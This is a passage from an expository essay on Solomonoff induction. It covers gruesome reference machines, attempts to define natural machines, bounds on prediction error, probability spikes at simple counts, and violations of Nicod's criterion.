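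Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words one starts with. For someone who starts with "green" and "blue", "grue" is more complicated because its definition mentions observation. *Bleen* is the reverse of grue and applies to observed blue things and unobserved green ones. A speaker who learned "grue" and "bleen" first would define "green" as "grue if observed and bleen if not", so "green" would be the more complicated word for that speaker.

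Solomonoff's theory seems to avoid this problem by measuring simplicity with programs instead of words. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, tests this with a run of ten zeros. A two-line Python program can print zeros forever, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes about six lines because it needs a counter. A learner that measures simplicity by the length of Python programs would therefore expect another zero.

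But Python is one language among many, and another could have two basic printing instructions, A and B. A prints a 0 for the first ten symbols and a 1 afterwards, and B does the reverse. A two-line program that repeats A then prints ten zeros followed by ones, while a program that prints zeros forever needs a counter to switch from A to B after the tenth symbol. Neth calls such machines "gruesome". They count as universal machines in the theory like any other, and a learner based on one may expect a 1 after ten zeros. Neth concludes that the theory gives no reason to expect another zero without a principled reason to prefer a natural machine to a gruesome one.

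An advocate can object that gruesome machines are contrived. Rathmanner and Hutter call such cases "more of a philosophical nuisance" that arises only in specially designed examples. To build a machine on which some long complex string has a one-bit program, the designer would need to know the string in advance. This objection is persuasive for Müller's million coin flips, but less so for the rival to 0101..., which anyone can describe in a sentence without having seen any data.

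### What would make a machine natural

To rule out contrived machines, advocates need a definition of a natural one. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a machine is natural if there is a short compiler for it on an agreed reference machine. Any compiler for a machine with a complex string built in has to contain that string, so it can't be short. They then assume that any two natural systems can interpret each other's programs using a single short program.

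There is no agreed reference machine, and picking the most natural one would be circular. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers requiring short compilers in both directions between machines, but finds that this too only moves the choice to the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the exact choice of machine isn't critical, because all natural machines give roughly the same complexities. They also note that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding programs, and that people may find it easier to agree on which encodings are natural, but they admit that the core problem remains.

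Even an agreed reference machine would not settle what follows 01010101. Suppose that any two natural machines can translate each other's programs with a 100-bit compiler, which is short by ordinary standards. Switching machines could then make the pattern's program 100 bits longer and the rival's 100 bits shorter. In the toy example, a change of four bits in each direction was enough to turn 17/19 into 2/19. The machine V is a plainer case. It runs U's programs with one extra bit, and a compiler for V on U only has to describe an alternating sequence with one break, so V is natural by any definition of "short" that admits real programming languages.

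Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. In his own example, the machine with the built-in string can run the ordinary machine's programs after reading one extra bit, while the ordinary machine has to read a million bits before it can imitate the other. This asymmetry suggests that unnatural machines may in general be the ones that are hard to imitate. To make this precise, he defined a random walk over all universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some other machine. The walk moves to that machine if it is also universal. If the walk eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would be natural weights. Averaging the algorithmic probabilities of all machines with these weights would give each string a single probability, without requiring anyone to choose a machine.

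Müller showed that the walk never settles by constructing an endless chain of universal machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches one. The walk can enter this chain and never come back. He compares this to a computer virus, because each machine in the chain mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself. Restricting the walk to certain smaller sets of machines gives stable weights, but somebody has to choose the set.

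He also gives a more general reason for the failure, which he thinks will defeat any other attempt. A computable rule can rename all the output strings without giving two strings the same name. If a set of machines has stable weights, so does the set with its outputs renamed by any such rule, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes the two sets. Flipping every bit after the eighth is one such renaming. It swaps 0101010101... and 0101010110..., so it turns any machine that favours the pattern into one that favours the rival. This is Goodman's argument with a renaming in place of a change of vocabulary.

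Averaging over machines does not remove the arbitrary choice either, because it replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights for machines. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a learner that puts a prior on all universal machines and mixes their predictions. The result is always a Solomonoff prior that some single machine would also have given, and every Solomonoff prior can arise in this way. The paper concludes that even if a natural class of machines exists, restricting the choice to that class would not be enough, because arbitrary weights on its members would also have to be ruled out.

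### Counting the output of small machines

A more practical approach is to run every small machine and count what they print. A small machine has little room for a deliberately built-in output, so a string that many of them print is probably common because it is easy to produce.

Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) did this on a large scale in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, using machines with five states and two symbols. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, following a table that specifies its action in each internal state. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries with 22 options each, so there are 22^10, or about 27 trillion, possible machines. They used symmetries to reduce the number they had to run to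 a little under 10 trillion. For example, every machine has a mirror image that prints its strings backwards.

Each machine starts on a blank tape. If it halts, its output is the part of the tape its head has visited. The estimated probability of a string is the share of halting machines that print it. For instance, there are 36 one-state machines, and 12 of them halt, six printing a 0 and six printing a 1. A theorem linking probability to program length then converts the share into an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. If one halting machine in 1,024 prints a string, the string's complexity is about ten bits, up to a constant.

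No general method can determine whether a machine will halt. A four-state machine that runs for more than 107 steps is known to run forever, but the researchers had no proven limit for five-state machines, and the longest-running one then known to halt took 47,176,870 steps. They stopped every machine after 500 steps, so their counts omit the output of any that would have halted later. They still obtained estimates for all 4,094 strings of up to 11 symbols and for most strings of 12 to 16.

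Tables like this can rank 010101010 against 010101011, which is close to asking what comes after 01010101. Whether the ranking settles that question depends on how much it reflects the strings rather than the kind of machine used. Soler-Toscano and colleagues present the values as those of one standard model of a Turing machine. They report statistical evidence that the method is robust, but comparing smaller and larger sets of the same kind of machine cannot reveal a bias that the whole kind shares.

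*On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) made the more useful comparison, between the outputs of small Turing machines and those of cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once according to the states of their neighbours. For strings of four symbols, the two rankings were strongly correlated, with a few strings in a different order. The paper expressed hope for a definition of complexity for short strings that would not depend on any constant. It also cited, in support of the method, the fact that strings were grouped with their mirror images and with the strings that swap 0 and 1. For Turing machines, at least, this is weak evidence, because the full set of machines contains the mirror image and the swapped version of every machine in it. If strings related in these ways are counted together, the 16 strings of four symbols form six groups.

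The correlation shows that two models not designed for this task give largely similar measures of simplicity, but not that those measures are correct. Both models build their outputs from uniform local steps, and neither has an instruction that behaves differently after the eighth symbol. Starting with machines that have such an instruction would produce a different table, and "small" would then refer to different machines.

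### Putting what one knows in front

Advocates most often reply that someone who sees 01010101 has already seen a great many other things. Hutter advises learners with specialist knowledge to place that knowledge in front of the data, and the same method applies here. If y is everything the learner knows and x is the new string, the learner predicts the continuation of yx, which is long even if x has only eight symbols. At the extreme, Rathmanner and Hutter take y to be all of scientific knowledge, and they expect the choice of machine to make almost no difference to the prediction.

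This works for many biases. Suppose a machine has a basic instruction for patterns that break after their eighth symbol, and y contains records of a hundred alternating sequences that continued well past that point. The general hypothesis "alternating sequences break after eight symbols" has then failed a hundred times, so it carries no weight by the time x arrives, however high its prior probability was.

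The reply fails if the machine has a bias that the background could not have revealed. Let N be the length of yx, and suppose the machine works like an ordinary one but flips every output bit after the Nth. The knowledge in y fits "the regularities continue" and "the regularities continue with every bit flipped after the Nth" equally well, but the second has the shorter program on this machine. The compiler for this machine is also short. Specifying a position in the billions takes fewer than 40 bits, and the compiler needs little more than that. A longer history requires a larger N, which adds only a few bits.

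An advocate can correctly say that no one would choose such a machine, and that anyone who chose a machine before seeing the data would be unlikely to pick this N by accident. But these are reasons to trust a particular choice of machine, and they don't depend on the length of yx. An advocate who appeals to y also concedes that, if y determines the prediction, the answer to "what comes after 01010101?" varies with what the learner knows, much as the Bayesian establishment view holds.

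### Agreement in the long run

The other common defence is that Solomonoff priors built on different machines eventually give the same predictions. Each Solomonoff prior dominates every other, so they all give probability zero to the same events. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, two Bayesian learners who agree on which events have probability zero, and who see the same data, will almost surely come to agree about everything still to come. Neth explains that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero as the data accumulate, except on a set of sequences to which the learners themselves gave probability zero.

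Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of Solomonoff priors, there are some such exceptional sequences on which their predictions never converge. The alternating sequence is not one of them, because it is computable and every Solomonoff learner therefore ends up predicting it correctly.

For computable sequences, the number of mistakes is also limited. If the learner always bets on the more probable symbol, each wrong bet adds at least one bit to its log loss, so the number of wrong bets cannot exceed the total loss in bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that the number of wrong predictions on a computable binary sequence is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and in this sense prediction works on any universal machine. It also calls the choice of machine a big open question, and bad choices do more harm to learners that act than to learners that only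 predict.

This result has the same form on every machine, but the limit it gives depends on the complexity that the chosen machine assigns. In the three-hypothesis example, the limit is five wrong bets when the pattern has the shorter program and nine when the rival has it, while the actual numbers of wrong bets are zero and one. On another machine the limit could be a million. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) makes the same point about speed, that the machine with the shorter description of a sequence makes less prediction error on it.

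Neth grants that long-run agreement may give the ideal priors some objectivity, though he goes on to show that their computable approximations need not have it. He also points out that long-run agreement doesn't help in the short run. After any finite number of green emeralds, there is still no argument that the next is more likely to be green than blue. Similarly, a theorem about what happens as the number of symbols goes to infinity doesn't help someone who has seen eight symbols and has to bet on the ninth.

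### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

In the toy example, the learner that predicts a break after 01010101 differs from the other learner only in which sequence counts as simple. It also gives more weight to shorter programs, and every theorem that holds for the other learner holds for it too, including convergence. This undermines the argument, made in many accounts of Solomonoff induction, that the theorems vindicate Occam's razor by showing that a learner that favors simple hypotheses predicts well.

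This supports Sterkenburg's point that the guarantees depend on dominance and hold just as well for a prior that gives the pattern the smaller weight. He adds that every predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, under which the outcomes to which the predictor assigns high probability have short descriptions. A preference for simple hypotheses therefore rules out no predictor until someone specifies how to measure description length.

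A weaker version of Occam's razor still holds. An infinite list of hypotheses cannot have equal positive weights, because the weights would add up to infinity. However one distributes the weights, only finitely many hypotheses can have more than a millionth each. Any machine also has only finitely many programs below a given length, so most of the hypotheses that need long programs must get tiny weights, whether or not one wants to favour simplicity. But this only constrains hypotheses far down the list. "Repeat 01" and "repeat 01 with a break after the eighth symbol" are both near the top on any machine that people would consider, and the weaker version doesn't determine which ranks higher.

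An advocate can still say that Python, C and the small Turing machines all make the unbroken pattern shorter, and that nobody has ever needed a language that makes it longer. That is a good reason to bet on a 0. But people designed those languages after long experience of a world in which patterns rarely break at arbitrary moments, and they chose basic instructions that suit it. Sterkenburg remarks that arguments for a particular machine look suspiciously like arguments for a particular inductive bias. On that view, the 17/19 comes from the experience that went into the choice of machine, and the theory contributes a guarantee that a learner with a worse machine would eventually catch up.

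## A long block that repeats

The patterns in the last two sections repeated one or two symbols, so the repeating part took very few bits to specify. A sequence could instead repeat a block of 20 random coin flips without end. A program that prints this sequence has to contain the block, because the block has no shorter description. If the program is 30 bits long, with 20 for the block and 10 for the instruction to repeat it, its prior weight is 2^(−30), about one in a billion. The fair coin again has a weight of 1/2.

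The learner does not know the block in advance, so it needs a repeating program for every possible block. There are 2^20 blocks of 20 bits, so these programs have a combined weight of 2^20 × 2^(−30) = 2^(−10).

### Twenty blind predictions

Half of the repeating programs start with a 0 and half with a 1, so together they give each first bit a probability of 1/2, just as the coin does. The first bit eliminates half of the programs and halves the coin's weight, so the odds between "some block repeats" and "fair coin" stay the same. The same happens with each of the next 19 bits. After the 20th, one repeating program is left with its original weight of 2^(−30), and the coin has a weight of 2^(−21), so the odds are still 1 to 512.

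The 21st bit is the first that can favour one explanation over the other. From that bit on, every match doubles the odds in favour of repetition, as it did for the short patterns. Nine matches offset the factor of 512, so repetition and the coin are equally probable after bit 29. By the end of the second block, repetition is 2,048 times as probable as the coin.

| Bits so far | Odds, repetition to coin | Probability that the next bit is right | Log loss still to come (bits) |
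| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 512 | 0.50 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 1 to 512 | 0.50 | 19.0 |
| 20 | 1 to 512 | 0.501 | 9.0 |
| 25 | 1 to 16 | 0.53 | 4.1 |
| 29 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 32 | 8 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 2,048 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.0007 |

The last column splits the learner's loss into two parts. The learner loses 20 bits on the content of the block, as it would if its prior included only the coin. It loses the other nine bits in learning that the block repeats, and this loss is the difference between the 10-bit instruction and the one-bit program for the coin.

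A longer block adds many more blind guesses during the first copy, but only slightly increases the evidence the learner needs to accept that the block repeats. With a block of a million patternless bits, the learner guesses blindly a million times. The instruction to repeat also gets longer, because it has to specify the block's length, but only by 20 or 30 bits. The learner would still accept the repetition within the first hundred bits of the second copy.

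### A limit on the total error

Log loss is one way to measure a learner's total error. A simpler way is to add up, over all bits, one minus the probability the learner gave to the bit that occurred. If the learner guessed each bit at random using its own probabilities, this sum would be its expected number of wrong guesses. In the example, the first block contributes 20 × 1/2 = 10 and everything after it contributes about 4.75, for a total of about 14.75.

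Dominance limits this sum on every sequence that has a hypothesis of its own in the mixture. Hutter gives a two-step proof. Write p₁, p₂, ... for the probabilities the learner gives to the correct bits. For any p between 0 and 1, 1 − p is at most −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. At p = 1/2, for instance, the two values are 0.5 and 0.69. The sum of the errors is therefore at most the sum of the −ln p terms, which is −ln of the product of the probabilities. That product is the probability ξ gives to the whole string so far. The second step is that the true hypothesis gives this string a probability of 1, so by dominance ξ gives it at least the true hypothesis's prior weight w. Hence

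(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + ... + (1 − pₙ) ≤ ln(1/w), for every n.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the limit also holds for the infinite sequence. A k-bit program has weight 2^(−k), so the limit is k ln 2, or about 0.69 errors per bit of program. For the repeating block, the limit is 30 ln 2, or about 20.8, and the actual total is 14.75. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) states the result for Solomonoff's learner, whose total error on a computable sequence with a k-bit description is at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

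The learner's errors add up to at most 20.8 over the infinite sequence, so they must shrink to zero, and its probability for the correct bit approaches one. The same total means that the error can exceed 0.1 at most 207 times and 0.01 at most 2,079 times. As with the short patterns, the number of wrong bets cannot exceed the total log loss, which dominance limits to 30 bits here.

None of these numbers depends on the period of the sequence. The total error is finite for a sequence that repeats every trillion bits, and for the binary digits of π, which never repeat. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* extends the result to random sources. Solomonoff's predictor makes finitely many errors whenever a predictor that knew the source would too.

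The same argument covers forecasts of any length. The probability ξ gives to the string so far never rises as the string grows and never falls below w, so it converges to a positive limit. Once it is close to that limit, the learner gives the entire remaining sequence a probability close to one. After two blocks, the toy learner gives endless repetition a probability of 2,048/2,049, whereas Laplace's rule gives every endless continuation a probability of zero.

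To get this result, the learner has to predict with the average of its hypotheses. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out that an error by a Bayesian mixture eliminates half of the hypotheses, while an error by a learner that follows only its single best hypothesis may eliminate just one. For example, a learner might start with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses. One predicts only zeros, and each of the others predicts a single 1 at a different one of the first 1,023 places and zeros everywhere else. If the sequence is all zeros, a learner that follows one hypothesis at a time and breaks ties unluckily can wrongly predict a 1 at every one of those places, while the mixture's total error is about 6.5.

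### Errors that come late

In that example, the mixture's error grows with each bit through the 1,023rd. It is 1/1,024 on the first bit, 1/1,023 on the second, and 1/2 on the 1,023rd, when only two hypotheses are left. The total error still stays within the limit of 10 ln 2, about 6.9.

Errors can also come much later. Suppose the 20-bit block repeats 50,000 times, a million bits in all, and then keeps repeating with every bit flipped. A million has a short description, so suppose the change of rule adds only 20 bits to the program, for a total of 50. Suppose also that the learner has a program of this kind for every 20-bit block, in addition to its other hypotheses.

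As with 0101... and its rival, the programs with and without the change produce the same bits until the change, so the odds stay at about a million to one in favour of the plain repetition. The learner therefore gives the true value of bit 1,000,001 a probability of about one in a million. It loses 20 bits at once, and its total error rises by almost one, from 14.75 to 15.75, which is still below the limit of 34.7 for a 50-bit program. That bit rules out the plain repetition, and the coin's weight is vanishingly small, so the learner predicts the next bit with near certainty.

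*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) puts the guarantee in more popular terms, saying that if the shortest program for a stream of data is N bits long, then after fewer than N errors Solomonoff's learner "predicts the future data perfectly". That is right about the number of wrong bets, but it suggests a moment at which learning is over. In the example, the learner bets correctly on 999,980 bits in a row and then gets one wrong. There is a last wrong bet, but no one can tell at the time that it is the last.

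No computable formula can use the length of a sequence's program to give the number of bits after which the learner always bets correctly. Suppose a formula f did this, so that after f(k) bits the learner bets correctly on every sequence with a program of at most k bits. One such sequence is zeros forever, and another is f(k) zeros followed by ones. A program for the second needs only the formula and k, and writing down k takes far fewer than k bits when k is large, so for large k both sequences have programs shorter than k bits. After f(k) zeros, the next bit is 0 in one sequence and 1 in the other, so the learner bets wrongly on one of them, which contradicts the assumption about f.

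For any particular k, a suitable date exists, because only finitely many programs have length k or less and the learner makes finitely many wrong bets on each of their sequences. But no program can calculate the date from k. An advocate can fairly say that this limit isn't specific to Solomonoff's learner, since the argument works against every predictor. Still, it means that a guarantee of finite total error is much weaker than a guarantee of being correct by a certain time, even for sequences with short programs.

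An observer also cannot use the limit to tell whether the learner has finished learning. The limit depends on the length of the program that produces the sequence, and no general method can find the length of the shortest such program. An observer who has seen the learner lose 29 bits on the first two blocks cannot tell whether the program is 30 bits long, which would leave almost nothing to lose, or 50.

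### When the learner is only approximately ideal

Any learner used in practice only approximates the ideal one, and it may make late errors even if the rule never changes. Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained neural networks on the output of random programs, note that inaccuracies at each step add to the limit. Even an inaccuracy of 0.001 per bit adds up to infinity, which leaves no finite limit.

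Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study approximations that are better than this on average. They assume that, on sequences drawn from the mixture, the approximate learner's total log loss exceeds the ideal learner's by at most η bits on average. They prove that the total error, measured by squared differences between probabilities, is finite for every source in the mixture. But the bound contains an extra term of order η/w, where w is the source's prior weight. For the repeating block, w is about a billionth, so an η of one thousandth of a bit allows a total error of about a million.

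They also show that the extra term is unavoidable in the worst case, using a construction that applies directly to the block. It changes the ideal learner so that, after seeing this block twice, the learner gives both symbols a probability of 1/2 for the next 500,000 bits. Only about one in 500 million sequences drawn from the mixture starts with those 40 bits, so the change raises the average log loss by less than a thousandth of a bit. On the repeating block itself, the altered learner has a good record after two blocks, but its next 500,000 predictions are no better than chance.

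The altered learner can do this on only a few of the 2^20 blocks, because doing it on all of them would raise the average log loss by hundreds of bits. Li and Teng prove that when the sources are drawn from the prior, the average extra error is only of order η. A good average score is therefore strong evidence that the learner predicts typical sources well, but weak evidence that it does so for any particular rare source.

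### The errors still to come

The limit on total error includes errors already made. Someone who has seen two full blocks wants to know how much error is still to come, and Chernov and colleagues address this question. In their example, the long block is a single symbol, an image of 512 by 512 pixels with about 16.8 million possible colours per pixel, and the sequence repeats this image forever. A patternless image of this size takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so the usual limit allows millions of errors, even though any sensible predictor expects the same image again after seeing it a few times.

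Their first bound captures this. After a string x of n symbols from a computable sequence, the log loss still to come is at most

K(rule given x) + K(n) + a constant.

The first term is the length of the shortest program that produces the rule of the sequence given x as input. After one image, that program only needs the instruction "repeat the input", and K(1) is tiny, so the bound falls from millions of bits to a constant. Likewise, the content of the 20-bit block no longer adds to the total after the first 20 bits. The remaining bits come from accepting the repetition, and the table lists nine of them for the toy learner.

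The second term, K(n), tends to grow with n, roughly like the logarithm of n for most values. The bound for the repeating block therefore gets looser as more blocks go by, although the toy learner's remaining loss falls towards zero.

Chernov and colleagues show that the K(n) term can't be dropped. Consider n zeros followed by ones forever, and let x be the n zeros. A short program can produce the rule from x by counting the zeros and switching to ones after that many, so the first term is a small constant. Yet the learner loses about K(n) bits on the next symbol, because nothing in the zeros it has seen indicates that the change comes after the nth. The first term doesn't count this information, since the program gets it from the length of x, so K(n) is needed to account for it.

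The second bound excludes this free information by allowing only programs that read x from the beginning, stop reading on their own, and give the same answer however much longer x becomes. "Repeat the first 20 bits" qualifies, but "switch after as many zeros as the input contains" does not. The bound replaces K(n) with the complexity of a number that measures how typical x is of the true source. For a computable sequence, that number is the log loss so far, apart from its sign. On the repeating block, the loss settles at about 29 bits, so this term stops growing. When a block of n zeros and a 1 repeats forever, the bound after one block drops from K(n) to K(K(n)). If n is a patternless number near a million, the bound falls from more than 20 bits to the few needed to write down a number in the twenties, up to the usual constants.

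The second bound still allows the full loss for a late change of rule, since a run of zeros contains no clue to where it will end. Both bounds also depend on the true rule, which the learner is trying to find out. The first 40 bits, two identical blocks of 20, are the same whether the toy learner's block repeats forever or the rule changes after a million. The loss still to come is less than a thousandth of a bit in the first case and about 20 bits in the second.

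## The millionth one in an unbroken run

The limits on total error leave open what Solomonoff's learner believes at one particular moment. Suppose it has seen a million ones and nothing else. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of a 0 after n ones is 1/(n+2), which falls a little with every bit. Solomonoff's learner also grows confident, because a short program prints ones forever, but its probability for a 0 goes up and down as the run gets longer. Hutter proved that after n ones this probability is

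2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor,

where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. The constant depends on the machine but not on n.

### The price of naming n

The probability of a 0 can't be much lower than this because a program that prints a run of ones needs only a few more bits to end the run with a 0. Given any program that prints at least n ones, we can put a short fixed instruction and the shortest program for n in front of it. The combined program runs the original until it has printed n ones, then prints a 0 and stops. This adds K(n) bits, plus a constant for the instruction. Every program that fits the run so far can be modified this way, so the modified programs together have at least 2^(−K(n)) of the total weight, up to a constant factor.

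The probability can't be much higher either. A sequence has at most one first 0, so the prior probabilities of "n ones, then a 0" add up to at most one over all n. A program can also approximate them from below, and no set of weights on the numbers with these two properties exceeds 2^(−K(n)) by more than a constant factor. To get the prediction, we divide by the prior probability of n ones. That probability never falls below a fixed positive value, so dividing by it changes the result by at most another constant factor.

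Hutter's bound covers every computable sequence, but it is informative only for very simple ones. If the sequence has a k-bit program, the upper limit is 2^(2k) times the lower limit. The repeating block has a 30-bit program, so the factor is 2^60, and the upper limit stays above one until K(n) passes 60 bits.

### 2^20 and its neighbours

The number 2^20, or 1,048,576, has a short description because a program for it is only slightly longer than a program for 20. Most numbers of that size have no such shortcut, so their programs must spell out about 20 binary digits and indicate where the digits end. A standard code does this for a number n in log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, which is about 8.5 bits for 20 and about 29 for a number near 2^20.

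| Ones so far | K(n), leaving out constants | 2^(−K(n)) | Laplace's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^20 | at most 8.5 bits | about 1/370 or more | about one in a million |
| A typical number near 2^20 | 20 to 29 bits | between 2^(−20) and 2^(−29) | about one in a million |

Nobody knows the constant, so these figures are not forecasts. If the instruction for taking powers of two adds ten bits, 1/370 becomes about 1/380,000. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and 100 bits can change a probability by a factor of 2^100.

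The result does imply that, on every machine, a 0 is eventually far more probable after 2^k ones than after most runs of similar length. This is because the gap in complexity between a power of two and a typical number near it widens as the numbers grow, while the constant stays the same. Depending on the machine, this may start well before 2^20 or long after it.

Rathmanner and Hutter note that a million is a simpler number than 982,093, so the learner gives a 0 a higher probability after a million ones than after 982,093, though still an almost negligible one. The numbers next to a million are nearly as simple, because "one less than a million" takes only a few more bits to describe. The learner therefore gives a 0 a raised probability after runs of those lengths too.

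Spikes must be rare because the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over all n is at most one. Fewer than a thousand values of n can therefore have 2^(−K(n)) above 1/1,000, and for most n it is at most 1/n. The learner's probabilities for a 0 also have a finite sum over the whole run, as the bound on total error requires, whereas the probabilities from Laplace's rule add up to infinity.

But the spikes never stop. The number 2^(2^20) has 315,653 digits and takes hardly more bits to describe than 20 does. If we leave out the constant, the learner would still assign a probability of around 1/370 to a 0 after that many ones. Laplace's rule would assign it a probability with more than 315,000 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

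### Whether the spikes are reasonable

Hutter admits that the spikes look odd, but calls them "not completely absurd". Some changes do come at simple numbers. People expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000, the number of cells in an early embryo increases in powers of two, and the number of petals on a flower is often a Fibonacci number. Numbers with short descriptions also appear more often on the web. He grants that nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates.

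These examples show that simple numbers are common in nature and in human records. The learner's prediction depends on a narrower claim, that long runs tend to break after a simple number of steps *counted from the learner's first observation*. Suppose a learner had recorded every day, from 1 March 1971, whether the world's computers were working. Its predicted probability of a break would have spiked on days such as 8,192 and 10,000 of its own count, in the 1990s, while 1 January 2000 was day 10,534. That date was special because programmers had stored years as two digits, which had nothing to do with when the learner started counting.

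Hutter's other argument is that people rarely know n. Nobody knows exactly how many black ravens ornithologists have seen, and someone unsure of the count has to average the predictions over all possible counts. How much this smooths the spikes depends on how unsure the person is. If the count could be any of a thousand numbers around 2^20, all equally likely, the spike of 1/370 still adds 1/370,000 to the average, nearly three times what Laplace's rule gives. With a million possible counts, the spikes among them add at most one in a million in total, again leaving out the constant.

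This works for a person with incomplete records, but the ideal learner receives the sequence from its first symbol. It therefore always knows n, and averaging doesn't change its predictions.

A better defence of the spikes is that they add little loss and improve prediction if breaks tend to come at simple counts. No learner can give equal weight to a break after every possible number of ones, but a learner without spikes could let the weights fall smoothly, roughly as 1/(n (log₂ n)²). If the run broke after 2^20 ones, that learner would lose about 29 bits on the 0, against about 8.5 for Solomonoff's learner. If the run never broke, both would lose only a bounded amount.

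This shows that the spikes do little harm, but not that the learner is right to have them. Whether breaks are more likely at simple counts depends on the source. The theory assumes that they are, while the smooth learner assumes that they are not. On an unbroken run, neither learner's predictions suffer much if its assumption is wrong.

### Believing the law

The learner's doubt about the law "ones forever" is its combined doubt about all the later bits. Unlike a learner that follows Laplace's rule, Solomonoff's learner can confirm this law, and the probability it assigns to the law approaches 1 as the run of ones grows.

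Rathmanner and Hutter extend this to a world with things other than ravens. Each observation is one of four symbols: a black raven, a non-black raven, a black thing that isn't a raven, or a thing that is neither. The law "all ravens are black" becomes the statement that a non-black raven never appears in the sequence. Among the programs that fit the data, the learner's belief in the law is the share of the total weight held by those that never print a non-black raven. If a computable source that never produces a non-black raven generates the sequence, this belief tends to one with probability one. The observations need not be independent draws, which matters because real observations of ravens aren't. *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?*, by Li, contrasts this with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's family of prediction rules, which generalises Laplace's rule and fails to confirm the law.

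Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that the learner approaches certainty extremely slowly. However many black ravens it has seen, there is some very large, very simple number ahead at which a short program prints a non-black raven. The remaining doubt after t observations is therefore at least 2^(−m(t)), up to a constant factor, where m(t) is the smallest K of any number from t onwards. The function m grows without limit, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. No program can compute the full schedule of how many observations it takes to bring the doubt below 1%, below 0.1% and so on. By contrast, with half the prior weight on "ones forever" and the rest spread over coins, the doubt after n ones was only 1/(n+2).

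### A black raven that lowers belief in the law

Leike and Hutter prove that Solomonoff's learner violates *Nicod's criterion*, the principle that observing an F that is a G increases belief in "all Fs are Gs". The principle, named after Jean Nicod, seems obvious when applied to ravens, since each black raven should make the law that all ravens are black at least a little more probable.

They begin with a universal machine on which the first black raven lowers belief in the law that all ravens are black. The machine gives a prior weight of 1/2 to an endless series of things that are neither black nor ravens, such as green apples. It gives 1/4 to black ravens forever, and slightly less than 1/4 to one black raven followed by non-black ravens forever. The small remainder is spread over all programs in the usual way, which keeps the machine universal. The law starts with a probability of at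 least 75%. Seeing a black raven rules out the first hypothesis, which fitted the law only because it included no ravens. The two main hypotheses left have nearly equal weights, and the law is true under only one of them, so belief in it falls to about a half.

To see when this happens in general, sort the programs that fit the data so far by what they do next.

| Group | Next symbol | Non-black raven, now or later | Fits the law |
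| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | wrong | never | yes |
| B | wrong | yes | no |
| C | right | never | yes |
| D | right | yes | no |
| E | none, the program prints nothing more | never | yes |

Let each letter also stand for the group's total weight. The new observation eliminates A, B and E. Belief in the law was (A + C + E)/(A + B + C + D + E) before it and is C/(C + D) afterwards. A little algebra shows that belief falls exactly when

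(A + E)/B > C/D,

that is, when the law had better odds among the eliminated programs than it has among the survivors. On the machine with the apples, A is about 1/2 and B is close to zero, while C and D are almost equal.

### Programs that fall silent

Leike and Hutter's main results hold on every universal machine, so they don't depend on the one chosen for that example. For any computable sequence that obeys the law, such as black ravens forever, a program in A or B has to depart from the sequence at exactly the present position t, so each group has a weight of about 2^(−K(t)), just like the 0 after n ones. The weight of C never falls below a fixed positive value, and the weight of D shrinks towards zero. The survivors' odds on the law, C/D, therefore grow without limit, while A/B stays within fixed limits. If E were empty, every observation after some point would raise belief in the law.

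But E is not empty, and its programs need not contain the number t. Leike and Hutter construct one that starts from a simple number n. Before it prints the symbol at each later position, it searches for a description of that position shorter than the position's own binary digits. If one exists, the program finds it, prints the symbol and moves to the next position. At the first position without one, the search never ends, so the program prints nothing more.

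If n = 2^100 and we ignore constants, describing n takes about 12 bits, so E weighs at least 2^(−12) when the program stops printing. D weighs at least about as much, because another short program prints a non-black raven at a slightly later position that also has a short description. The product DE is then about 2^(−24) or more. B is at most about 2^(−100), because position t has no short description, and C is at most 1, so BC is at most about 2^(−100). Since DE is greater than BC, E/B is greater than C/D, and the next black raven lowers belief in the law.

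With the unnormalised prior, belief in the law drops infinitely often on every computable sequence that obeys the law, even one that consists entirely of black ravens. The drops shrink towards zero, since belief still tends to one.

Normalising removes group E, because it assigns zero probability to the sequence ending. After normalising, belief fails to rise at most finitely many times on any given computable sequence. Some of those failures may be large, since the fall from 75% to about 50% doesn't depend on silent programs.

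A black raven can also lower belief in the law more sharply if it comes as a surprise. After a long series of green apples, the learner is almost certain of the law. If a black raven then appeared instead of the next apple, it would eliminate the program that prints apples forever. The remaining programs would be those that print something new at exactly that position, and at least a fixed share of their weight would belong to programs that later print a non-black raven. Belief would therefore fall from nearly one to a value clearly below one, however long the series of apples had been. This holds with or without normalising. Leike and Hutter combine such surprises into an incomputable sequence on which even the normalised learner violates the criterion infinitely often.

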